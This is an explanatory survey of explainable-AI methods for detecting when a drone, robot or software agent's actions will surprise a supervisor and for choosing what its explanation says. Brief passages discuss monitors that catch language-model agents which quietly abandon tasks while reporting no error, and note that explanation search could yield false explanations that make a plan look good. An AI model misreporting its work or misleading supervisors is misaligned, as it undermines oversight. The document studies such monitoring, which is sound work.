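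Whether the layer flags an action as unexpected depends on which actions count as available. Suppose the drone's planner deletes the ridge route as soon as it receives the wind forecast. The valley route is then the only one left, so it is also the preferred one, and the layer does not explain why the drone is in a no-fly zone. Myers and Gervasio list resource limits, deadlines and physical restrictions as reasons for breaking a preference, and a planner may use the same kinds of constraint to discard options early. The layer should therefore compare the choice with the options that the supervisor would think of. The origin of a preference also matters, because it can come from the user, a developer or the system itself, and a supervisor is unlikely to be surprised when the system breaks a preference they never knew about.

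To find options with equivalent effects, the layer must compare both the actions and their results. Suppose a drone can reach Fire 47 along the river in 21 minutes or over the hills in 22. The hill route takes 4.8% longer, which is within a 5% tolerance, so the layer treats the results as equivalent. The routes share hardly any ground, so a supervisor who expected the river route may wonder why the drone flew over the hills. But the drone may have taken the expected route, and the calculation does not identify which route that is. The tolerance must also cover everything the supervisor cares about, so the routes are not equivalent if the hill route uses twice as much battery.

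The obvious way to spot a change of plan is to compare the drone's actions with a plan that it shares with its supervisor. When there is no shared plan, Gervasio and colleagues rely on inertia, the assumption that a drone will keep moving in the same direction towards the same target. The layer has to learn how much the drone's course normally varies, or it will report every swerve around a tree. A message that the drone has detected a new group needs no further explanation, but if the drone only reorders targets the supervisor already knows about, the message must include the reason.

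A drone that must collect equipment before going to a fire may seem to be flying aimlessly even when it is following its plan. The layer can project the drone's course forward, find the target it seems to be heading for, and compare that with the real one. This trigger suits machines that move through space, but a coding agent has no course to project, and a programmer watching it open files can only guess at its goal.

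One action can set off several triggers. For example, the turn towards Group 5 changes the plan, depends on a sensor reading the supervisor lacks, and may be rare in the logs. Myers and Gervasio give no rule for combining the resulting messages, but one sentence about the growing fire and the new order of rescues would cover all three triggers.

Some systems use similar rules without tying them to surprise. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), an agent that makes soup with a person announces its next subtask when it switches subtasks, when the person is in its way, when a step is essential to finishing the dish, and when it has moved a set number of tiles since its last message. Switching subtasks resembles SRI's change of plan, but the agent announces the switch even if the person expected it. The distance rule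 only produces regular status updates. Such rules are easy to program, but the person has to work out which messages matter.

### Classifiers and their scores

In the patent application, Myers and Gervasio turn the triggers into *classifiers*, programs that sort cases into categories. Each classifier covers one type of surprise. It receives the action, its context and its rationale from the behaviour model and estimates whether the action is likely to surprise the user. Engineers can write a set of rules or a network of probabilities by hand, or train a decision tree, a linear model or a neural network on examples.

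The judgement can take several forms:

- a plain yes or no
- a grade, from "very surprising" to "not at all surprising"
- a category, such as surprising to novices, to experts or to everyone
- a probability, such as a 30% chance that the action will surprise

With a graded output, the layer can give an explanation only when the score passes a threshold. The categories could also reduce the problem of treating everyone alike, since the layer could send messages meant for novices only to novices.

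However, the inputs (action, context and rationale) describe only the system, not what this supervisor has already seen or been told. After the drone has explained ten diversions to fast-growing fires, an unchanged rule will make it explain the eleventh too. Detectors fitted to one user, such as the one in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), add that information.

Hand-built rules are appealing in large part because they do not require examples of surprised people. To train a learned classifier, somebody has to show people many actions and record their reactions. But the scores that rules produce are hard to interpret. If the drone takes an action in 5% of similar cases, the action does not necessarily have a 95% chance of surprising the supervisor, who may have asked for it a minute ago.

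### Why false alarms can outnumber warranted messages

Gervasio and colleagues do not report detection or false-alarm rates for their triggers, so the following example uses invented numbers to show what such rates would mean. Suppose a team of drones takes 400 actions in a shift, eight of which would surprise the supervisor. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the surprising actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

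| | Number of actions | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprising | 8 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary | 392 | 19.6 | 372.4 |
| Total | 400 | 26.8 | 373.2 |

The supervisor gets about 27 messages, of which only about seven are warranted. The detector is good by ordinary standards, but there are 49 ordinary actions for every surprising one, so even a low false-alarm rate yields more messages than the surprises do. The share of warranted messages, or *precision*, is:

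precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Here π is the share of actions that are surprising, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. In the example, this gives 27%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 29%. If a stricter threshold cut the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 60%, the supervisor would get about nine messages, and 55% would be warranted. However, about three surprises would go unexplained instead of one.

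Using seven triggers makes the problem worse. If each had a 5% false-alarm rate and the false alarms were independent, 30% of ordinary actions would set off at least one trigger, producing about 118 messages in the shift. To keep the total at 5%, each trigger's rate would have to stay near 0.7%. Real triggers overlap, so the true total would be lower, but an engineer who tests them one at a time will still underestimate how many messages the whole layer sends.

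Accuracy is the wrong measure here because a detector that never flagged an action would be right about 392 of the 400 actions, or 98%, while the detector in the example is right about only 95%. Horvitz and colleagues had this problem when they trained JamBayes to predict surprising traffic 30 minutes ahead, so they reported misses and false alarms instead. At many bottlenecks, the system could predict about half of the surprises with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The researchers used a commuter model to determine what counted as a surprise, without asking commuters.

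Monitors for language-model agents can also produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested ways to detect when agents serving simulated airline and shop customers stopped before finishing the job but reported no error. One detector combined the model's internal state, errors from its tools and the text of its messages. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, it caught 63% of the failures. Nearly every alert was correct in the test data, where 87% of the runs had failed. If only 5% of runs failed, 25% of alerts would be correct, and if only 1% failed, 6% would be. The paper recommends using such a monitor to rank runs for human review. It also reports that a language model asked whether each run had failed labelled 99% of them as failures.

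Language models that decide for themselves when to speak can also be too eager. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch a person code, write or go about daily life and choose when to offer help. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, spoke up in 98% of the cases where help was welcome, but 52% of its offers were unwanted. A smaller model that Fu and colleagues trained to estimate whether help was needed and whether it would be accepted spoke up in 99% of those cases, and 23% of its offers were unwanted. Models newer than GPT-4o may well do better. The 52% cannot be compared directly with the 5% in the drone example, because the 52% is a share of the offers made and the 5% is a share of the ordinary actions. Calculated the same way as the 52%, the drone figure is 73%.

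### Setting the threshold

Where to set the threshold depends on what silence and interruption cost. Let p be the probability that an action will surprise the supervisor, C<sub>s</sub> the cost of leaving a surprise unexplained, and C<sub>i</sub> the cost of a needless message. Silence has an expected cost of pC<sub>s</sub>, and speaking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C<sub>i</sub>. The layer should speak when silence costs more, which happens when:

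p > C<sub>i</sub> / (C<sub>i</sub> + C<sub>s</sub>)

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derives an equivalent threshold for LookOut, a program that reads a user's email and decides whether to offer to schedule a meeting. If an unexplained surprise is nine times as harmful as a needless message, the layer should speak whenever the probability of surprise is above 10%. Horvitz notes that the threshold should change with the situation. If the supervisor is concentrating on another task and an interruption does three times its usual harm, the threshold rises to 25%. If silence becomes more harmful, for instance because the drone is about to do something irreversible, the threshold falls.

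Weighing the harm of needless messages against that of unexplained surprises also helps determine whether the detector in the drone example is worth having. If a needless message counts as one unit of harm and an unexplained surprise as nine, the total for a shift is 72 units without the layer and about 27 with it. If a surprise counts as only two, the total is 16 without the layer and 21 with it, so the supervisor would be better off with no messages. The layer breaks even when a surprise is about 2.7 times as bad as a needless message. Few teams will know these values precisely, but they can often tell whether a surprise is roughly as bad as an interruption or ten times worse.

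The formula only works if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about one in five of the actions given a 20% chance of surprising someone actually does. Fu and colleagues compared two rules for when to offer help, using a model whose probabilities they had not corrected. A fixed threshold of 50% caught 92% of the cases where help was welcome, while a threshold calculated from the costs caught only 39%, and a larger share of its offers were unwanted. With corrected probabilities, thresholds that took account of costs and need did better than fixed ones. A layer built on SRI's rules would need a similar correction before anyone could use the formula, and that would require data on what surprises people. Until then, engineers can only adjust the threshold by trial and error.

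When LookOut is unsure, it can ask whether the user wants help instead of acting or doing nothing. It therefore has two thresholds, a lower one for asking and a higher one for acting. A drone's layer could similarly show a small mark on the map that the supervisor can open or ignore. A mark takes less attention than a message, so more false alarms are acceptable, but a busy supervisor may overlook it.

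Another option is to limit the number of messages. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives software agents a budget for the questions they may ask a user and also measures how demanding and how justified each question is. For a drone team, the layer might send only the five highest-scoring explanations in an hour. This requires a good ranking, but not accurate probabilities. But surprises tend to arrive together, so if the wind changes and every drone diverts, the budget could run out just when the supervisor most needs to know why.

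### Predicting failure in software agents

Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, proposes a layer that looks much like SRI's but watches for failure. It serves *low-code* agents, which people without programming skills assemble from ready-made parts. A second, smaller agent monitors the first one's plan, its next tool call and its recent actions, and hands the task to a person when one of three triggers fires:

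- *Repetition*: the agent makes the same call with the same parameters, say, more than three times.
- *Complexity*: the task is ambiguous, involves high stakes or touches several systems.
- *Delay*: a call or the whole task takes unusually long.

The person receives the original request, the conversation, any partial results and the state of the task. They also get a summary of what the agent was trying to do and which trigger stopped it.

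In Xu's experiment, an agent succeeded in 75.8% of 512 runs without the monitor and 83.6% of 517 runs with it. Xu credits the monitor with the improvement, but its handovers can account for at most one of the extra successes. The monitored agent succeeded 432 times, about 40 more than it would have at the lower rate, yet it handed over only three tasks, and only one of those ended in success. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must have produced the rest. Runs without the monitor lasted an average of 10 microseconds, which is too short for a call to a language model, so the tasks were evidently simulated. Xu also tested only one type of failure and did not measure how people responded to the summaries.

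Repetition is a weak sign of failure in other agents too. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a detector for repeated tool use flagged only 27% of the failed runs, and 14% of the successful ones. In most of the failed runs the agent gave up early, often with a polite handover to a human, so it had little chance to repeat itself.

An unexpected action is not always an error, so even a perfect failure monitor would not replace a surprise detector. SRI's triggers could also miss a failure, such as an agent politely giving up on a refund, because nothing the agent does looks odd. Failure and surprise can overlap, as when an agent repeatedly calls the same broken service while its user waits. A failing agent needs someone to take over or repair it, but a surprising one may need only a sentence of explanation.

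Training data is also easier to get for failure than for surprise. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trains a monitor to warn of failure during a run, using recorded runs that are often labelled only as a success or failure overall. Software can often supply that label, for example by checking whether a booking in a database is correct, but no database records whether the supervisor was surprised. SRI's norms let engineers build a detector without data on surprise, but they still have to ask the people who receive its messages to find out how often it is right.

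## Spotting unexpected actions from what a particular user expects

SRI's general rules give a supervisor on their first day the same messages as one who has watched the drones for years. To tell the two apart, the layer needs a model of the individual user. Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler's 2022 formal framework, summarised by Dominik and Drechsler, gives the layer and the supervisor separate models of how the system works and separate beliefs about the situation. The layer can look up its own model and beliefs in its records, but whether an action needs explaining depends on the supervisor's model (M<sub>A</sub>) and beliefs (B<sub>A</sub>), which the layer cannot observe directly and has to approximate. The approximations range from a short list of habits to a complete copy of the planning problem as the supervisor sees it.

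### A list of expected next actions

Wang, Calandra and Klös describe the simplest working detector in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. It is for robots whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and plans. For every action *a*, the robot stores a set N(*a*) of the actions that the user expects to come next. When it adopts a plan, it works through the plan in order:

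1. Take an action *a* and the action *b* that follows it.
2. If *b* is in N(*a*), go on to the next pair.
3. If *b* is not in N(*a*), mark *b* for an explanation, which the robot gives just before it carries *b* out, and add *b* to N(*a*).

In the paper's example, a user asks a kitchen robot to move the dirty cups from a table to the dishwasher. The user expects the robot to start at the table because it is nearer. Instead, the robot first drives to the dishwasher to open the door, which it cannot do with its hands full. The accompanying table shows the detector applied to this plan, with invented sets of expected actions.

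| Previous step | Expected next | What the robot does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's order | Go to table | Go to dishwasher | Explanation |
| Go to dishwasher | Open door, load cup | Open door | Silence |
| Open door | Load cup | Go to table | Explanation |
| Go to table | Pick up cup | Pick up cup | Silence |
| Pick up cup | Go to dishwasher | Go to dishwasher | Silence |
| Go to dishwasher | Open door, load cup | Load cup | Silence |

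The first row needs a small addition to the published algorithm, which compares only neighbouring actions within a plan. A plan's first action has no neighbour before it, so the user's order has to count as the preceding step. The third row shows a weakness in the detector, which explains the same decision twice because it stores pairs of actions without the reasons for them. Anyone who has just heard that the robot will open the door before fetching the cups will already understand why it now heads for the table.

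After this run, both pairs count as expected for good. If a faulty sensor sends the robot to the dishwasher first next week, when the door is already open, the robot won't explain why. It also won't explain if the user missed or has forgotten the first explanation. SRI's rules have the opposite fault, since they trigger an explanation for the eleventh diversion to a growing fire just as they did for the first. Storing the reason with the pair would help in the faulty sensor case, because "door shut" would no longer match the situation.

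The sets can start empty, but then the robot explains every pair the first time it occurs, and a robot with 30 actions has up to 900 pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest filling the sets in advance with actions that usually go together, such as opening a door and going through it. They also suggest separate sets for each user, because the person who ordered the cleaning knows why the robot is entering the kitchen but someone else in the house may not.

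The detector assumes that people want explanations of actions that surprise them, and Wang and colleagues first checked this in an online survey. The 33 volunteers were students, doctoral researchers and faculty members, most of them aged 25 to 34. They saw a still picture of a kitchen with a robot and read at least three of six short texts, each about a household task in which the robot did something odd. After each text they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like an explanation. (They also rated several possible explanations.)

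In the 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation (the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no) by 3.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.93 to 5.62. If the statistical model used ratings from 1 to 5, the estimated chance of wanting an explanation was 42% for people who were not surprised at all, 71% for a rating of 2 and 89% for a rating of 3. Surprise is therefore a good guide to whether someone wants an explanation, but a layer that explains only surprising actions would still leave some people without an explanation they want.

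The survey's analysis seems to treat the 120 responses as independent although each person gave several, which would make the confidence interval too narrow. Every text described an odd action, so the 42% is weak evidence about routine ones. Respondents could also say yes without any inconvenience, whereas a message from a real robot interrupts whatever the person is doing. Finally, the survey tests only the idea behind the detector. Wang and colleagues built a simulated household robot that runs the algorithm, but they did not check whether the pairs it flags are the ones that surprise people.

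### Correcting the user's model

A list of habits cannot show why the user expected something else. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) use a much richer model of the user. They describe the task twice, once as the system's planner represents it (M<sub>R</sub>, for robot) and once as the user sees it (M<sub>H</sub>, for human). Each description contains the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. M<sub>H</sub> combines what the earlier framework splits into M<sub>A</sub> and B<sub>A</sub>.

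Let C(π, M) be the cost of a plan π according to model M, or infinity if the plan would not work there, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The system's best plan, π*, needs an explanation when

C(π*, M<sub>H</sub>) > C*(M<sub>H</sub>)

In other words, the user can see what looks like a better plan. An explanation ε is a set of corrections to M<sub>H</sub>, and it is *complete* when the system's plan looks optimal afterwards:

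C(π*, M<sub>H</sub> + ε) = C*(M<sub>H</sub> + ε)

*Model reconciliation* is the search for such corrections, and the smallest complete set is a *minimally complete explanation*.

Suppose a drone can reach Group 5 by three routes. The supervisor's information is an hour old, so the supervisor's model and the drone's model give different flight times.

| Route | Supervisor's model | Drone's model | What has changed |
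| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the road | 8 minutes | 20 minutes | Smoke slows the drone down |
| Over the forest | 12 minutes | 14 minutes | A crosswind has picked up |
| Across the lake | 13 minutes | 11 minutes | The headwind has dropped |

A fourth difference is that the supervisor also does not know a charging pad at the base has failed. The supervisor expects the drone to follow the road, but it sets off across the lake. If the drone mentions only the smoke, the road rises to 20 minutes in the supervisor's model and the forest becomes the best route, at 12. If it mentions only the wind over the lake, the lake falls to 11 minutes, but the road still looks better at 8. With both corrections, the lake is the fastest route. The drone could say, "I am crossing the lake because smoke is slowing flight along the road and the headwind over the water has dropped." It can leave out the crosswind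 and the charging pad.

Another pair of corrections works. If the drone mentions the smoke and the crosswind, the supervisor's times become 20, 14 and 13 minutes, and the lake is again the fastest option. This explanation is just as short, but the supervisor now expects the drone two minutes late. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that minimal explanations are often not unique, and that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. Caglar (2025), in *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, explores whether language models can guide the search toward more plausible corrections.

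A minimal explanation can also stop working when the user learns something new. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who thinks the robot can simply pick up a block and drive off needs one correction, that driving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again because it seems to lack a step. The researchers therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, which stays valid whatever else the user learns about the system's model. In this example, it consists of two corrections, that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

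Minimal explanations can be much shorter than a full list of the differences between the two models. In four test problems about stacking blocks, the models differed in ten places, and two or three corrections were enough. But in four problems about transporting goods, the models differed in five places, and the explanations needed four or five corrections. The search can also be slow, because ten differences allow 1,024 possible models and the search must solve a new planning problem for each one it tries. In one of the block problems, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. A drone that has to explain its turn before making it would need a faster approximation.

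Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea on people. Participants first explained a robot's route to a teammate by correcting the teammate's outdated map. Most of the 12 who could say as much as they liked listed every difference, while most of the 10 asked to be brief gave minimally complete explanations. Another 27 people then played a game in which they judged whether a robot's route was the best one. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost five for requesting an explanation. They usually judged correctly after an explanation.

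However, players also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best one on their own map. The penalties made them cautious, and people do not work out the optimal route at a glance. Some players asked much more often than others, with few in between. The definition is weak here because it treats an action as expected if it is optimal in the user's model, but a person may fail to see that a plan is optimal, or may not care that another would be a minute shorter. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for mixed teams, notes that designers can use a more realistic measure of what the user expects without changing most of the algorithm. For the drone, a simple version would ignore differences of less than two or three minutes.

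### Changing the plan instead

The drone could also avoid the surprise by flying along the road, as the supervisor expects. Planning researchers call such a plan *explicable*. The road route needs no message, but it takes 20 minutes instead of 11, which matters to people waiting for rescue. It also leaves the supervisor's map wrong, so the next drone will face the same problem. Sometimes the expected plan is impossible, and the system has to give an explanation anyway.

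Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, look for a compromise. Their planner considers plans that would look optimal to the user after some set of corrections, and chooses the one with the lowest value of

|ε| + α × (C(π, M<sub>R</sub>) − C*(M<sub>R</sub>))

|ε| is the number of corrections, the bracket is the extra cost of the plan compared with the system's best one, and α sets how much that extra cost matters. The drone has three options.

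| Route | Extra flight time | Corrections needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Across the lake | 0 minutes | 2 (smoke and lake wind) |
| Over the forest | 3 minutes | 1 (smoke) |
| Along the road | 9 minutes | 0 |

If a correction counts as less than three minutes of flight (α above ⅓), the drone should cross the lake and explain itself fully. Between three and six minutes, it should take the forest route and mention only the smoke. Above six minutes, it should fly along the road and say nothing. It makes sense to give corrections a high weight when the radio link is poor and a low weight when lives depend on speed. In the researchers' search-and-rescue maps, the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while plans that matched the user's expectations had a cost of 16.

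These numbers cover only the robot's side of an explanation. They leave out the user's effort in reading a message or making sense of an odd plan. The method also takes more engineering work than adding a layer to a finished system. A layer that only watches and explains can send the two corrections, but it cannot avoid them through a different route unless the planner uses the layer's output before choosing.

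*Expectation-aware planning* makes explanations part of the plan. In the version described in *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019), telling the user a fact is an action with its own cost, and the planner chooses messages and movements together. Some movements also inform the user. In one example, a robot crosses a damaged building while a commander follows its progress on an old map. The commander wrongly thinks that one corridor is clear, another has a fire and a door is locked. The robot's best route takes eight moves at a cost of 10 each.

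When a message costs 1, the robot takes this route and reports the true state of both corridors. When a message costs 100, two messages would add 200 to a route that costs 80, so the robot goes through the door instead. The commander sees the door open and learns that it was unlocked, so the robot needs to report only the blocked corridor. A self-reflection layer could likewise leave out facts that the supervisor will see within seconds, unless seeing them would cause the alarm the message was meant to prevent.

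Sreedharan and colleagues also converted the whole problem into an ordinary planning problem, which existing software can solve. This method solved 39 of 75 test problems within the time limit, compared with 22 for the older search through possible models. But it requires the planner to have a complete description of the user's beliefs.

### Where the model of the user comes from

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the system already has the user's model, in the same format as its own, and acknowledge that a real system would have to learn it. The assumption is more reasonable in some settings than others. After a building collapses, the commander probably has the old floor plan. A drone team's software can record which maps and messages it has shown on the supervisor's screen, but it cannot tell which of them the supervisor has taken in.

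Another approach is to infer what people think from what they do. Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built a robot that cooks with a person in a video game. The robot works out the best division of labour and then compares the person's movements with those it would expect under each possible plan. Suppose it starts with a 70% probability that the person will fetch the plate, as its own plan requires, and 30% that they will fetch more lettuce. The person then walks in a direction that is 20% likely for someone fetching the plate and 90% likely for someone fetching lettuce. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are fetching the plate falls to

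(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.34

When this probability drops below a threshold, the robot explains its own current task and the one it expects the person to do. The calculation also accounts for how often the robot has already given explanations. Wang and colleagues' detector treats an explanation as final, whereas this robot can still detect from the person's later movements that an explanation failed.

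Gao and colleagues compared the inferring robot with one that never explained anything and one that explained itself once the player had been inactive for 9.3 seconds. They analysed data from 27 players, each of whom made two orders of apple juice. On the first order, players with the inferring robot were faster than those without explanations (p = 0.044). They were not significantly faster than those with the robot that waited for inactivity, and the overall comparison of the three groups was not significant either. On the second order, the groups did not differ significantly. Players rated the inferring robot as more helpful than the other two.

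The method suits a teammate who moves around and does part of the work, because a supervisor who watches a screen gives the layer few actions to learn from. Gao and colleagues' robot also treats its own plan as correct and speaks when the person departs from it. It therefore detects unexpected actions by the person, who may or may not be surprised by the robot.

People often notice a robot's mistake without showing it, so a self-reflection layer cannot rely on watching for a puzzled face. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) studied 240 conversations between 40 people and a robot that talked them through recipes and made deliberate mistakes, such as interrupting or leaving out information. After each exchange, the participants pressed a button to show whether they had noticed a mistake, and they reported one in 27% of the 2,600 exchanges.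 Computer-vision models that analysed the participants' faces did barely better than chance. The same models could recognise confusion in short clips of very expressive people, and human raters found only about half of the robot's mistakes, so much of the problem is that the participants' faces showed few signs of having noticed.

A calm face is therefore poor evidence that a user expected an action. A visible reaction also comes too late if the explanation is meant to prevent the surprise. Janssens and colleagues recommend that robots ask for feedback where they need it. The drone's layer could offer a button marked "I didn't expect that", which would also supply the data on surprise that SRI's classifiers lack.

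A language model can sometimes work out what a user believes from a question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use one in a wheelchair with a robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", the model matches the words with the robot's records, where the object may appear as a green mug. It then makes up to four checks:

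1. Does the robot know this kind of object? It does not know pineapples, for instance.
2. Can it carry out the action now? If so, there seems to be no disagreement, and it says so.
3. Has it located such an object nearby?
4. Is the action waiting for something else to happen first? Before pouring, for example, the robot must be holding a container. If the action does not appear in its records at all, the robot has no such skill.

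The robot bases its explanation on the first check that reveals a mismatch. It never builds a full model of the user, because the user's question shows which part of that model is relevant. But the robot has to wait for that question, so the method cannot replace a detector that flags unexpected actions before the user asks.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a dialogue in which a human and a robot explain things to each other, to shrink the gap between what each expects the other to do and what the other does. The proposal covers mental models that are correct but incomplete, so it can fill in a fact that one side lacks, but it does not cover false beliefs. It also describes how to measure whether repeated exchanges bring the two models closer to each other and to the truth.

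### What happens when the model is wrong

The drone's choice of route shows how a wrong model of the supervisor can spoil an explanation. Suppose the layer records that the supervisor has seen the smoke because it was on the screen, but the supervisor was looking elsewhere. The layer then wrongly infers that the supervisor expects the road to take 20 minutes, the forest 12 and the lake 13. Telling such a supervisor that the headwind has dropped would be enough to make the lake look best, so the drone mentions only that. The real supervisor still thinks the road takes 8 minutes and doesn't know why the drone isn't using it. If the layer also assumes that the supervisor knows about the wind, it sends no message.

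The opposite mistake, explaining the smoke to a supervisor who already knows about it, is less serious because it only adds half a sentence to read. When it is unclear what the supervisor knows, the layer should usually include the fact, although the burden of needless messages still limits how often it can do this.

A wrong model of what the supervisor expects does more harm when the drone changes its route based on it. Suppose the layer wrongly infers that the supervisor has missed the smoke, and the drone flies along the road to avoid surprising them. The supervisor has seen the smoke, so they are surprised when the drone flies straight into it, and the drone also arrives nine minutes late.

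The system's own model can be wrong too. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the system's model. They note that without this rule, the same search could produce false explanations that make a plan look good. But if a faulty sensor reports smoke that isn't there, the drone will replace the supervisor's correct belief with its own mistaken one.

Besch and colleagues let the user dispute what the robot says. If the robot says it cannot open a drawer because it is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its record. If the user insists that an object is present, the language model, which can also process images, searches the camera image for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If the object still isn't found, the robot adds it to its record based on the user's statement and asks the user to steer the arm towards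 it so the robot can record its position.

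## Choosing what the explanation says

When the layer flags the drone's turn, its record has dozens of entries, but the supervisor has time for only a sentence or two. The layer has to choose a few facts and put them into words.

### Context, rationale or both

Myers and Gervasio's car left its usual route because a distant accident had made another route faster. The faster route is the rationale, and the accident is the context. If the explanation gives only the rationale, the passenger learns the purpose of the change but can't check it, and may wonder why the usual route was fast enough yesterday. A passenger told only about the accident can look it up and will probably guess the rationale.

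The accident is the more useful part of the explanation here because the car has always picked the fastest route and only the traffic has changed. In the formal framework that Dominik and Drechsler summarise, the passenger has a good model of the car but an outdated belief about the road. Context corrects a user's beliefs about the situation. The accident would not explain the route to a passenger who thought the car always took the shortest one, because an accident does not make a road any longer. That passenger would need to hear the rule, since rationale corrects a user's model of the system.

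The patent claims do not quite follow this division between context and rationale. They require both when the user merely lacks information, although context alone would often be enough. In the claims for an unusual situation, the rationale is the rare event itself, although that is a fact about the situation.

A system without stored goals has no rationale to look up, so the layer has to infer one. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a way to do this for self-driving cars. Software counts what the car did in each situation and what happened next. From these counts it calculates the probability that the car will go on to achieve a given goal, such as letting a pedestrian cross. A high value may only mean that the goal is easy to achieve, so Montese is working on a second measure, the highest probability the car could reach if it chose every action to achieve that goal.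 A car at 0.6 may be pursuing the goal as well as it can if the maximum is 0.6, but it probably has other priorities if the maximum is 0.95.

### What people find useful

Respondents to the kitchen-robot survey in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* also rated the usefulness of six types of explanation on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the explanation contains | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
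| --- | --- | --- |
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 | 0.87 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 | 1.01 |
| All current beliefs | 3.88 | 1.09 |
| All current intentions | 3.34 | 1.20 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 | 0.89 |
| The bare action | 1.53 | 0.88 |

What an explanation included mattered more than its length. Naming only the goal lowered the rating most, by 2.8 points, while listing all the robot's beliefs lowered it by 0.5 and including one superfluous action lowered it by 0.3. If the layer cannot tell whether a fact matters, including it is usually a smaller mistake than leaving it out.

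The low scores for the goal and the action are unsurprising, because respondents had just read about both in the scene description. A supervisor just starting a shift may not know the drone's goal and could find it more useful to be told. Wang and colleagues also report no statistical test of the differences between the ratings. Respondents could read at leisure, so long explanations were less of a burden than they would be during a fire.

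Failures may call for a longer explanation. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested whether explanations helped non-experts identify what had gone wrong with a robot and how to fix it. Explanations worked when they gave both the state of the surroundings and the actions that had already succeeded. The successful actions were especially important for internal faults, which nobody can see by looking at the scene. For example, if a drone reports that it reached the fire and opened its water valve but no water came out, the supervisor can rule out the navigation and the valve. A message about a change of route would not need those two facts.

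### From a plan to a message

Wang and colleagues' content algorithm selects the key contextual factors. It uses the nested structure of these robots' programs, in which one step of a plan can be a smaller plan. Each plan has conditions that must hold before the robot adopts it.

In the dishwasher case, the plan for putting away a used cup contains a smaller plan for opening the dishwasher. The smaller plan applies when the door is closed and has two steps, going to the dishwasher and opening the door. The user, who expected the robot to go to the table, finds the first step odd. Suppose that the larger plan applies when there is a used cup on the table. The algorithm then works like this:

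1. Collect the conditions of the current plan and of every plan above it in a set, Γ. Here, Γ contains "door closed" and "used cup on table".
2. Provisionally mark the last step of the current plan as the end of the explanation.
3. Go through the steps from the odd one onwards, and check whether each changes anything in Γ. Going to the dishwasher changes only the robot's position, which is not in Γ. Opening the door changes "door closed".
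4. Mark the first step that changes something in Γ as the end, and stop searching.
5. Return Γ and the steps from the odd one to the end.

The robot could then say, "The dishwasher is closed and there is a used cup on the table, so I am going to the dishwasher to open it."

The published definition of Γ has a gap, however:

Γ<sub>i</sub> = ⋃<sub>π ∈ P(π<sub>i</sub>)</sub> γ(π)

Here π<sub>i</sub> is the current plan, P(π<sub>i</sub>) is the set of plans above it, and γ(π) is the set of a plan's conditions. Because P(π<sub>i</sub>) excludes π<sub>i</sub>, the formula leaves out "door closed". The robot would say only that there is a cup on the table and that it is going to open the dishwasher, which would not help someone who expected it to fetch the cup. If no other plan contained the current one, Γ would be empty and the robot would list its actions without giving a reason. However, Wang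 and colleagues' description of the algorithm includes the current plan's conditions, as do the steps above.

Even the corrected message doesn't explain that the robot opens the door before fetching the cups because it needs free hands. The algorithm omits this reason because it uses only the conditions of plans, and free hands are a requirement of the action. It also can't drop conditions that the user already knows, so a robot with five levels of plans would list the conditions of all five.

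### Explaining why the system did not do something else

A user who wonders why the robot doesn't fetch the cups first has an alternative in mind, which researchers call the *foil*. A contrastive explanation gives only the reasons that help explain why the system chose its action over the foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how to generate such explanations for agents built on beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI).

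The method arranges the agent's goals in a tree, with the overall goal at the top and single actions at the bottom. Some branches are alternatives, and the agent chooses one of them. An action can have three kinds of reason: desires (the goals above it in the tree), beliefs (facts that made the action possible or ruled out other options) and *valuings* (preferences between options that were available).

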